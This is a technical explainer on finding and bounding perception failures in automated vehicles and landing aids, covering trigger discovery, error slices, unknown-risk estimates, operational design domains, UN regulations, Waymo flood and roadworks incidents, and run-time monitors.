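The same calculation for each state gives the following table. The middle value in the third column follows from Adee's other figures.

| Lidar performance | Probability before | Chance of no certain detection | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.2% | 70% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 35.6% | 60% | 35.6% |
| High | 32.2% | 50% | 26.8% |

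The missing detection is weak evidence because the experts expect a missing detection half the time even from a lidar that performs well. If they had put the chance of a missing detection at 5% for high performance and 20% for medium, the probability of low performance would have risen to 72%. The network can also update the probabilities of occlusion and reflections, so that engineers know which of the two to examine first. But the result depends on the accuracy of the probability tables, and these numbers are guesses.

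The network can show that a trigger has become more probable only if the trigger is one of its nodes. To find missing nodes, Adee fitted the large network to 80% of the recordings and searched the remaining 20% for scenes to which it assigned unusually low probability. Experts examined the scenes flagged by the test for occlusion, attributed 56 to chance and saw signs of a possible new trigger in 65. In the scenes flagged by the test for misses, they suggested traffic density, vehicle dimensions and cars on trailers as possible triggers, but also found labelling errors, which are not triggers.

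Adee then added some of the suggestions to the network and repeated the test. With traffic density included, the number of improbable scenes fell by about 25% for misses and by about 50% for occlusion, so the experts accepted it as a trigger. Adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving increased the number by 29%, and they rejected it. The difference between motorways and towns remained unresolved, because the recordings contained 199,645 data points from motorways and only 863 from towns. (Elsewhere the thesis gives the size of the dataset as roughly twenty thousand labelled instances, so these totals are uncertain.)

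The search method in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) assumes that if a scene contains more improbable observations than expected by chance, a triggering condition caused them. The paper acknowledges that chance alone can also produce such a scene, so experts review each one. The method also can't find a trigger that left no trace in the recordings.

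### Splitting test results by condition

After testing, a team can label each recording with its conditions and compare error rates across conditions. Zhu and Feng did a simple version of this when they compared miss rates at different distances. *WildDash*, a collection of driving images, comes with labels for the visual hazards in each image, so developers can calculate how much a given hazard affects their algorithm.

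The labels limit what a comparison can show. Adee found that the lidar detector missed cars only slightly more often in rain than in sunshine, and suspects this was because the recordings contained mostly light rain. A developer who concluded that rain is harmless could badly underestimate how many cars the detector would miss in a downpour.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples in each group. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a lidar detector meets its performance target in every condition. If one confidence threshold has to work in all of them, the method divides the permitted probability of wrongly passing a test by the number of conditions. With 20 conditions and a total of 5%, each test is allowed a 0.25% probability of wrongly passing. A condition with no failures then needs about 6/p independent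 samples to support a failure probability of p, twice as many as under the rule of three. If even the lowest threshold fails, the paper proposes recording more independent data or asking for a different allocation of the permitted error at vehicle level.

### Automatic discovery of weak groups

Developers can also have software search for the conditions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of inputs whose expected loss, a measure of error, exceeds the average by a chosen margin ε:

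E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε

The failures in a group should also resemble each other, because unrelated failures don't show engineers what to correct. Many earlier methods dealt with classifying whole images. *VISLIX* (2025) argues that these methods are poorly suited to object detection, where the object and its immediate surroundings matter most. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that a search for detection errors must consider how objects are arranged in space.

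*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes that might cause errors, such as an object's visibility, the clutter behind it or the sharpness of the image, and to label every object with them. The software then goes through combinations of three attributes, drops those with fewer than ten examples and reports as "error slices" the groups whose average IoU is at least 0.2 below the overall average. For cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a public driving dataset, it reported between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors. In a separate test on estimating body posture from images, the models performed poorly on people who were lying down, wearing black or crossing their legs.

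These large totals can overstate the number of triggers, because the same badly detected car can belong to many overlapping groups and small groups can look bad by chance. Recall, the share of objects found, is a simpler measure that shows the effect of chance. If a detector has 90% recall on a test, ten objects drawn at random from it have a 7% chance of including three or more misses, which would put their recall at least 20 percentage points below the average. Among 10,000 groups of ten with no real trigger, about 700 would look this weak.

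Some of the weaknesses are probably real, though. On average, the worst 10% of the slices overlapped by 86% between the four detectors. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task itself, but all four detectors ran on the same images, so a few unusual images could also have affected them all. A test on new data is more convincing. When they added 500 training images from the weakest groups, the mAP of one detector rose from 0.651 to 0.683, whereas adding 500 randomly chosen images raised it only to 0.655.

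To predict weaknesses that the test data didn't contain, the software also took a known error slice and replaced one label with a similar one, which might mean changing "night" to "dusk". YOLOv8 performed 64.6% worse on the predicted slices than it did overall. This method can only find weaknesses similar to known ones, and only for attributes that the language model generated.

### Image corruptions and simulation

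Engineers can easily create conditions missing from the test set by altering its existing images. They add noise, blur, darkness or artificial fog at several strengths and run the detector on every version. The hand-drawn boxes remain valid because no object has moved. The resulting curve shows how the miss rate rises with the strength of the corruption. This helps engineers compare detectors, but a filter that whitens the whole image evenly imitates fog poorly, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters the light of headlamps. The curve also doesn't measure how often fog of a given density occurs on the road.

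In simulation, engineers can change the whole scene. They specify parameters, such as the height of the sun and the position of a parked van, and a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. A search program runs scenes, measures the danger in each, and varies the parameters of the most dangerous ones to find worse ones. This finds failures much faster than random driving because the program can use near misses to choose which scenes to run next. AIT's plan for testing vision systems combined this kind of search with rendered images, then grouped similar scenes so that engineers could test one from each group.

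These searches find only conditions that the simulator can represent. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates layouts in the game engine Unity and flags a layout as an unknown hazardous scenario if it causes a navigation system to violate its safety limits. Because the tool describes space with a grid of symbols and does not vary the rendered picture, it can look for occlusion, clutter and narrow passages, but not for glare. The share of runs that fail does not measure how often the system would fail in use, because the tool deliberately looks for failures.

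### Confirming a suspected trigger

Most of these searches produce correlations. If a detector misses more cars in rain, the cause could be water on the lens, spray from other vehicles or heavier traffic on rainy mornings. To confirm a trigger, engineers change only that factor. In a simulator, they can run the same scene with a wet road and a dry one. The two images in *PaniCar*, with emergency lights off and on, are a comparison of this kind, provided nothing else changed between them.

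When engineers compare a detector's results on the same images before and after adding a condition, only the results that change help show whether the condition has an effect. Suppose they add rain to 1,000 images from separate scenes, each with one car. The detector misses 40 cars that it found before and finds 5 that it had missed. If the rain had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 5 would occur less than once in ten million tests. This doesn't prove that real rain would have the same effect, since the editing itself may have caused the errors. Engineers can check for that by making an equally extensive but irrelevant change to the same images.

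Nobody can change the weather in a recorded drive. Adee instead uses a calculation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which estimates what would happen if somebody set a factor x to a given value:

P(miss | do(x)) = sum over z of P(miss | x, z) × P(z)

Here z is a confounder, a factor that influences both x and the misses. In Adee's data, traffic density appears to be one, because it affects how many cars are hidden and how well the lidar detects them. In one area beside the vehicle, the detector's miss rate for largely hidden cars was 79% before the adjustment for traffic density and 95% after it.

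To illustrate how such a difference arises with invented numbers, suppose the detector misses 75% of the hidden cars in dense traffic and all of them in light traffic. If 84% of the hidden cars were recorded in dense traffic, the observed miss rate is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.79. But if only 20% of all cars were in dense traffic, the adjusted rate is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.95. Adee points out that with a limit of 80%, a developer who looked only at the observed rate would have wrongly accepted the system. The adjustment works only for recorded confounders, and Adee concedes that traffic density may itself act through a variable missing from the network.

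After confirming a trigger, developers can estimate how much it contributes to the risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses a method, based on an annex of ISO 21448, that applies the failures-per-hour calculation to a single trigger, using the trigger's frequency instead of the encounter rate. Old recordings can help developers estimate the probability of hazardous behaviour, but according to the paper, they still need more samples to reach the required confidence.

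### Combinations of harmless factors

Changing one factor at a time identifies causes well, but it misses factors that are dangerous only together. In this invented example, the numbers are misses per 1,000 encounters:

| | High sun | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1 | 2 |
| Wet road | 1.5 | 40 |

An engineer who starts with a dry road and a high sun and changes one factor at a time sees 2 misses with a low sun and 1.5 with a wet road. Adding both increases to the baseline of 1 miss gives a prediction of 2.5 when the sun is low and the road is wet. The actual number is 40, because a wet road reflects the low sun into the camera.

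With ten conditions at five levels each, varying one condition at a time takes only 41 tests, but testing every combination is impractical. As a compromise, engineers can choose tests so that every pair of levels from different conditions occurs at least once. This takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen, but it can miss a dangerous combination of three conditions.

Chen and colleagues faced the same problem in their search. Adding an attribute to a group can make the detector perform better or worse on it, so software that discarded harmless-looking groups early would miss some dangerous combinations. They instead discard groups with fewer than ten examples. This loses no larger groups, because adding attributes can only shrink a group, but the discarded groups are likely to include rare triggers.

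### Estimating the triggers nobody has found

After all these searches, some triggers will remain unknown. The rate at which new ones still turn up in test drives gives an indication of how much risk they carry. Suppose a test fleet drives 100,000 hours and has 200 perception failures, which engineers assign to triggers. If 12 of the triggers appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will have a new trigger is

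12 / 200 = 6%

At two failures per 1,000 hours, this corresponds to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour from undiscovered triggers, or one in about 8,300 hours.

The estimate works because triggers seen only once were nearly missed. If a trigger causes a share p of all failures, the probability that it appears exactly once among n failures is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all triggers and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the expected share of failures caused by triggers absent from a sample of n − 1 failures. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many triggers exist.

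Rare triggers make the estimate of unknown risk unstable. A trigger that causes one failure per 100,000 hours on average will not appear in about 37% of 100,000-hour test campaigns, so it will add nothing to their estimates even though it remains unknown. In another 37%, it will appear exactly once and raise the estimate even though it has now been found. These errors cancel out on average across campaigns, but a developer has only one. If the unknown risk consists of hundreds of small triggers, their errors largely balance each other, but a few rare triggers that cause severe crashes can leave the estimate far off. The calculation also gives a fatal crash the same weight as a harmless jolt of the brakes.

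The estimate of unknown risk also depends on how engineers sort failures. If they divide failures in low sun into narrower triggers, such as low sun on a wet road and low sun behind a lorry, more triggers will appear only once, and the estimate will rise even though the vehicle hasn't changed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a known condition. It estimates the total probability of conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples, because one example rarely shows how well a model performs.

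Developers also tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it seems low enough, which makes them more likely to stop when chance has made it too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an estimator that remains valid whenever the developer stops, whereas the ordinary Good-Turing calculation assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Like the rule of three, the new estimate still applies only to the mix of conditions in the test.

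## Setting operating limits from known weaknesses

Once developers know that a condition makes perception fail, they can keep the vehicle out of it or restrict how the vehicle operates in it. Either way, they have to write the limit into the operational design domain (ODD) precisely enough for engineers to test it. For example, engineers can test "visibility of at least 200 metres" with an instrument, but "no fog" is too vague because two people could disagree about whether the same conditions count as fog.

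### Writing a domain that engineers can test

ISO 34503, the 2023 international standard for describing these domains, sorts the attributes of a domain into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Developers give each attribute a range or a list of permitted values. An invented domain for a motorway system might include these entries:

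| Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with a central barrier |
| Visibility | At least 200 m |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour |
| Speed | Up to 110 km/h, or 70 km/h if rain exceeds 2 mm per hour |
| Sun | Any position, except low and straight ahead on a wet road |

Engineers can use each range to decide what to test. The system must still work at 9.5 mm of rain per hour, and at 10.5 mm it must recognise that it has left its operating domain. A description such as "low and straight ahead" would need to be given as angles before engineers could test it in the same way.

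The last two entries link several attributes, which can avoid restricting service more than necessary. In the earlier example of low sun and wet roads, the detector missed 40 objects per 1,000 encounters when both conditions occurred together and at most 2 otherwise. Suppose each condition is present in 10% of encounters, independently of the other. The average is then 1.5 misses per 1,000. Excluding all encounters with low sun or a wet road would reduce the average to 1.0 but remove 19% of encounters. Excluding only those with both would reduce it to 1.1 and remove 1%.

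Developers also need a rule for conditions that the domain doesn't mention. If the rule permits them, the vehicle may operate around hazards the developers never considered, such as kangaroos. Under a rule that prohibits them, the vehicle has to recognize that a condition is unlisted and stop.

For aircraft, engineers can translate the limits into properties of the image. Dario and colleagues describe a specification by Cappi and others for a system that finds the runway during landing. It starts from conditions for the whole system, such as the aircraft's position, and uses projection matrices to calculate where the runway will appear in the image and how large it will be. It also covers the visual features that people use to recognise a runway. Engineers can then check whether any image falls within the limits, using either recorded flight data or the image itself.

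With invented numbers, the basic calculation for a runway seen straight on is

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × runway width / distance

If the permitted distance is 1 to 5 kilometres and the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide will appear between 90 and 18 pixels wide in the image. If the training images contain hardly any runways narrower than 30 pixels, the developers have little evidence that the system works beyond 3 kilometres. They can collect more images or reduce the maximum permitted distance. Cappi's team made a broadly similar comparison when they checked whether LARD, a public collection of landing images, represented their specified domain.

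### Exclusions and conditional limits

An exclusion forbids operation in a condition, whereas a conditional limit allows it with a restriction, such as a lower speed. Excluding fog lowers the failure rate by reducing the number of encounters in fog per hour. If the car instead drives slowly in fog, it still has most of those encounters, but each one is less likely to fail because the car can detect an obstacle later and still stop in time.

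A lower speed prevents a crash only if the sensors detect the obstacle early enough for the car to stop. If glare hides a stopped car until the last few metres, driving at 70 km/h instead of 110 makes the crash less severe but doesn't prevent it, so excluding that condition is the better choice. But exclusion works best when the operator can predict the condition before the trip. A car that meets a fog bank on a motorway is already in the excluded condition, and it still needs a safe speed until it can leave the road.

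### How detection range limits speed

Suppose the vehicle detects a stationary obstacle at distance d. During the reaction time t it continues at speed v and covers v × t. It then brakes with deceleration a and covers another v²/(2a). To stop before the obstacle, it needs

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest permissible speed:

v = −a × t + √(a² × t² + 2 × a × d)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a range of 120 metres permits a speed of 32.2 m/s (about 116 km/h), and a range of 50 metres permits 20 m/s (72 km/h). The braking value is moderate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an online record of amendments to a UN vehicle regulation, 5 m/s² is the minimum performance for the service brakes of buses and heavier trucks.

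Rain can shorten the detection range and make the road slippery at the same time, and the limit has to allow for both:

| Reliable detection range | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 116 km/h | 91 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 57 km/h |

The hardest value to determine is d, because detectors become less reliable with distance instead of failing at a fixed range. The lidar detector that Zhu and Feng tested, for example, missed a far larger share of distant vehicles than of near ones. Developers need the distance by which the system has detected the obstacle in almost every encounter, which is much shorter than the average distance of first detection. If "almost every" means all but one in a million, then by the rule of three they need 3 million encounters without a late detection in each condition that has its own speed limit.

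The reaction time must include everything that happens between the first usable image and the start of braking. If the tracker waits for several detections before it accepts an object, and this raises t from 0.5 to 1 second, the limit for a 50-metre range falls from 72 to about 64 km/h. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't lose the obstacle again before it brakes. At 72 km/h with a range of 50 metres, the car has no spare time if this happens. At 54 km/h it needs only 30 metres to stop, so it can miss the obstacle for another 1.3 seconds.

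The formula also applies only to stationary obstacles that are visible from the full distance. If a vehicle is approaching at 72 km/h in the same lane and doesn't brake, the car has to detect it 140 metres away to stop before they meet. Even then, they will collide unless the other vehicle stops or swerves. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead could not have been detected at 50 metres. Bends and hill crests also shorten the view, however good the detector is. Driving slowly is also risky on a motorway, where the traffic behind may be travelling at 120 km/h.

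### What each kind of limit does to the fog example

In the earlier fog example, the system had 1.1 × 10^-4 failures per hour, 10^-4 of them from fog. Perfectly excluding fog lowers the rate to 10^-5, or one failure in 100,000 hours instead of one in about 9,000. If fog is present 1% of the time, a taxi fleet that runs around the clock loses about 88 hours of service a year. These hours may fall on a few winter mornings when many people want a taxi, and some of those people will then drive through the fog themselves.

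A speed limit in fog could keep the service running. If it made failure ten times less likely in each foggy encounter, the total would be

10^-5 + 0.1 × 10^-4 = 2 × 10^-5 failures per hour

If the vehicle recognises fog too late to avoid it in one encounter out of ten, excluding fog gives the same total. Whether exclusion is safer than slowing down therefore depends on how reliably the system can recognise the condition.

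### What the rules require of manufacturers

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while the driver can attend to something else. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, wrote part of the systems' operating domain into the regulation. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text also limited the speed to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes.

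The higher limit made detection range more important. UN working group minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs list forward detection ranges among the subjects of the proposed changes, along with strategies for adapting speed when detection range or braking is impaired. These strategies follow the same reasoning as the speed calculation, and under them the vehicle has to adjust its limit while driving.

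The original regulation also sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. Lexploria, a legal research service, gives the value at 60 km/h as 26.7 metres, a gap of 1.6 seconds. With the reaction time and braking used above, a car needs 36 metres to stop from that speed. The 26.7-metre gap is enough when the vehicle ahead brakes, since that vehicle also needs distance to stop. It may be too short if the vehicle ahead swerves around a stationary car it had been hiding. For situations without specific requirements, the regulation compares the system with a competent and careful human driver.

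On 24 June 2026 UNECE's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, including UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global technical regulation, explains that manufacturers must describe the operating domain's geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. They must also monitor their vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis.

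So the manufacturer has far more freedom to choose the domain than under Regulation 157, but it is also responsible for making sure the system can handle what happens there. A UN text on driver assistance, available in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines an automated driving system as one that can manage all situations reasonably expected in its domain without further input from the driver. If the domain includes November driving in a valley prone to fog, the manufacturer could hardly argue that fog there was unexpected.

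The new rules lack a common vocabulary for describing domains. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group listed an ODD taxonomy among the items the original versions don't address. One manufacturer might therefore set its limit at "heavy rain" while another uses millimetres per hour, and an authority could not easily compare the two. Regulation 185 also applies only in countries that have joined the underlying UN agreement and haven't objected to the regulation. The United States has not joined the agreement.

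In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain of each driverless service. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed by the robotaxi company Waymo, refers to a November 2025 approval that added San Diego, Sacramento and other areas. Local emergency officials can also impose temporary limits. Sierra Daily News reports that the state's new regulations let them declare a restricted zone, which driverless cars must not enter and must leave if already inside.

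### Waymo's restrictions for floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek. Since the car had detected the water, the weakness lay in how the system judged the flood or responded to it.

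Waymo restricted its operating domain the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

Despite the restriction, another empty Waymo got stuck on 20 May when a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta, in *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before the company's own triggers took effect. A journalist riding in a different Waymo that day got stuck three times. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), she describes the car entering one flooded road at normal speed. That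 sounds more like a missed detection than the San Antonio case does, but a passenger's account can't establish what the car detected. The April restriction concerned faster roads, so it may not have covered some of these streets. Waymo suspended service in six cities.

Waymo had hours of warning before a storm on 18 November but still left cars on flooded streets. It first reduced its San Francisco fleet, and at least five cars were stranded before or during the full suspension that followed, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Before the next storms, on 23 November, it stopped all Bay Area service at 4 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending all service is the most reliable way to keep cars out of conditions they can't handle, but also the most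 expensive.

News reports can't show how often such restrictions work, because a storm that strands no cars rarely makes the news. Waymo also paused service in San Francisco for a flash flood warning in December 2025, and KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* mentions no cars stuck in water. The Atlanta case shows that a limit tied to a forecast or warning fails if flooding starts before the forecast or warning is issued.

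A restriction by type of road is easier to enforce, because the map shows where the motorways are. Waymo restricted motorway driving after its cars repeatedly entered motorway construction zones. On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo began updating the software in mid-June and began returning to motorways on 25 June.

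This restriction kept Waymo's cars out of motorway construction zones by keeping them off motorways, but the problem returned after Waymo lifted it. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and that the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from all California motorways in November. The DMV won't lift the ban until it has evidence that Waymo's corrections work. The June update may well have reduced the number of these errors, but nobody has published figures that would show it.

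### Errors that don't follow human categories

People define operating limits by broad conditions such as "rain", "night" and "motorway", but a model's errors may not line up with them. A detector may work in most heavy rain but fail on a dry afternoon because of a particular pattern of shadows.

The objection is less serious when errors are concentrated in the excluded condition. In the fog example, 91% of the failures occur in the 1% of encounters that involve fog, so excluding fog would prevent most failures even if the category fits the model's errors imperfectly. If failures had nothing to do with fog, excluding it would remove 1% of the failures and 1% of the service, leaving the failure rate per hour of driving almost unchanged. Developers can compare the share of failures removed with the share of service lost before adopting any limit, if their tests include enough of the condition.

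Additional limits usually bring less benefit. Suppose that after excluding fog, the developers find that low sun accounts for 5% of the remaining encounters and 20% of the remaining failures. Excluding low sun as well would reduce the rate only from 10^-5 to 8 × 10^-6 per hour and would remove about five times as much service as excluding fog did.

Some weaknesses can't become operating limits. No operator could manage a separate rule for each of the thousands of weak groups that Chen and colleagues reported from their automated search. If a model performs poorly on people in black clothes, a taxi company can't keep its cars away from them, because it can't choose which pedestrians its cars meet. It could slow its cars wherever there are pedestrians, but that limit would apply to nearly every city street.

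Limits written as image properties, as in the runway example, describe the model's input more directly than a word like "daylight" does. But weather forecasts don't include image contrast, so an operator still needs ordinary weather limits to decide whether to send the vehicle out. The model can also detect an object correctly in one image and miss it in another with the same brightness and contrast.

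## Detecting at run time that conditions have exceeded the limits

A limit on rain or visibility protects a vehicle only if the vehicle detects when conditions exceed it. The ODD monitor checks for this during the drive. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), if the monitor misses the change, the automated system may keep driving as before, but with no guarantee that it can still bring the vehicle to a safe stop if something fails.

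### What an ODD monitor reads

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines automated trucks that run between freight hubs. It sets out two claims about the monitor that developers have to support separately. The first is that the monitor classifies the current conditions correctly, and the second is that it recognises when those conditions are outside the permitted ones. Suppose the limit is 10 mm of rain per hour. If a sensor reads 8 mm when 12 mm is falling, the first claim is false. If the sensor correctly reads 12 mm but the software compares that reading with the limit for a different road, the second claim is false.

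The readings can come from several places:

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position and map | Type of road, tunnels, edge of the service area | The map may lack new roadworks |
| Weather service | Rain, fog and flood warnings on the route | A report may be too old or too coarse for one stretch of road |
| Rain and light sensors | Water on the windscreen, brightness | They measure at the car, not 200 metres ahead |
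| Vehicle state | Speed, wiper setting, wheel slip | Wheels slip only once the car is on the slippery surface |
| Camera, radar and lidar data | Visibility, glare, blocked sensors | The sensor that supplies the reading may itself be impaired |

Most ODD monitors apply fixed rules to these readings, such as "outside the domain if visibility is below 200 metres". Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such monitors. But the rules must allow for measurement error. If a visibility estimate can be 20% too high, the threshold must be set at 240 metres to ensure that actual visibility is at least 200 metres.

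A single switching point also causes trouble when conditions fluctuate around it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* warns of rapid switching in and out of the domain. A common remedy is two thresholds. The monitor might declare an exit when visibility falls to 240 metres but permit normal driving again only after it has stayed above 300 metres for a minute.

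Some rules are hard to write. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues that engineers can often name the range of a single parameter but can hardly define in advance how parameters interact when they depend on something as complex as weather. One alternative is to learn the rules from data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* trains a monitor on conditions in which an object detector worked reliably and expresses the result as "fuzzy" rules, where a condition such as "dark" can hold to a degree. People can read these rules and use them in a safety case, but the rules come from one training dataset, so they are weakest for conditions that are rare in it.

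Monitors can also recognise an approaching limit and restrict the vehicle's functions while it still performs normally, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes. This works well for limits the vehicle can predict from its route and the time. The sun's position depends only on time and place, so a car with a planned route can calculate that in ten minutes it will be driving west with the sun 8° above the horizon. It can't calculate whether a cloud will cover the sun or whether the lorry in front will reflect sunlight.

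### A runway monitor without weather data

Dario and colleagues built an ODD monitor for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The monitor doesn't look at the image. It uses the aircraft's position, which a satellite receiver could supply, and its attitude, which motion sensors could supply, and checks six values:

| Value | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
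| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Dario and colleagues applied the same ranges to LARD, the public collection of landing images, and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images fell within them. They removed the rest before training the detector.

The written domain also requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and no fog or rain, but the monitor can't check these conditions because the dataset has no record of weather or lighting. For a second test, the experimenters added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to 2,212 images at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so this monitor can't detect any of the disturbances. An aircraft two miles out on a perfect approach passes every check even if the camera image is almost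 white. Dario and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares properties of the image with those of the training data.

### Recognising a degraded sensor

A blocked lens is easiest to recognise while the vehicle is moving. Mud on the glass stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, so a monitor can check for a patch that hardly changes when its surroundings do. This comparison doesn't work at a standstill, and a car that starts its trip with frost on the lens has no earlier images from that morning to compare.

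A monitor can detect glare by counting saturated pixels, but even a small saturated patch can be dangerous. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 45 pixels wide at 80 metres. A saturated patch of 60 by 60 pixels can hide the car completely while covering less than 0.2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image. A bright sky can saturate a far larger area without hiding anything. The monitor therefore has to locate the part of the image that shows the lane ahead and give it more weight.

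Fog reduces contrast with distance, which gives the monitor something to measure. If an object has contrast C₀ up close, its contrast at distance d is roughly

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

where β describes how dense the fog is. By a common convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which works out at about 3/β. Suppose the camera sees one lane marking at 20 metres and an identical one at 40 metres, and the farther one has 47% of the contrast of the nearer one. Then

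e^(−20β) = 0.47

β ≈ 0.038 per metre

visibility ≈ 3/0.038 ≈ 80 m

At a visibility of one kilometre, the ratio would be 94%. The method easily separates dense fog from clear air but is less precise near a limit. A measured ratio of 55% instead of 47% raises the estimated visibility from 80 to 100 metres, and a slightly worn or shaded marking could cause an error of that size.

Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, also loses range in fog. Droplets reflect some of the light close to the car and weaken the rest, so a monitor can look for many near reflections together with missing distant ones. It can also check for reflections from the road. A beam pointing 2° downwards from a sensor 1.8 metres above a flat road should hit the surface about 52 metres ahead. If the road reflections disappear, fog or dirt may be the cause, but a wet road can also reflect the light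 away from the sensor like a mirror.

Radar loses little range in fog, but mud or wet snow on its cover can block it. A blocked radar and a working radar on an empty road both report few objects, so the monitor may have to wait for something the radar should detect, such as a guard rail or a passing lorry.

Testers need to know how quickly a monitor responds as well as how often it is right. Suppose a monitor checks ten images per second and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If these errors were independent, it would produce 36 false alerts an hour, which few drivers would tolerate. Waiting for ten flagged images in a row would suppress most brief errors, but it would also delay every correct alert by at least 0.9 seconds, during which a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers more than 22 metres.

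### The warning-time budget

An alert from a driver-assistance system helps only if the driver can still act on it. The monitor has to recognise the condition, the system has to decide what to do, the warning has to reach the driver, and the driver has to respond. The car then still needs room to brake. With D as the distance to the hazard when this sequence starts, the earlier condition for stopping in time becomes

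v × (t_recognition + t_decision + t_warning + t_driver) + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Suppose recognition takes 1 second, the decision and the warning take half a second each, and the driver takes 2 seconds to react. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car covers 100 metres in these 4 seconds. If fog limits visibility to 80 metres and a stationary car comes into view at that distance, the moving car reaches it before the driver has touched the brake.

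Faster software alone can't solve this. Even if the system recognised the problem and warned the driver instantly, the driver would have only 0.7 seconds before needing to brake at 5 m/s², as in the earlier example with the same speed and distance.

Driving more slowly makes room for the sequence. The table keeps the visibility at 80 metres, the braking at 5 m/s² and the system's share at 2 seconds, and varies the driver's response time. These response times are assumptions, chosen to show how sensitive the result is:

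| Driver's response time | Highest speed at which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 61 km/h |
| 2 s | 53 km/h |
| 4 s | 40 km/h |
| 8 s | 27 km/h |

A driver who is watching the road with a foot near the brake belongs near the top of the table, while one who has to look up from a phone and work out what the alert means belongs further down. In an October 2026 overview of Tesla's driver assistance, Digital Trends describes how people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly. The drivers who most need a warning may therefore be the slowest to respond. Budgeting for the average response time would leave roughly half of drivers too little time.

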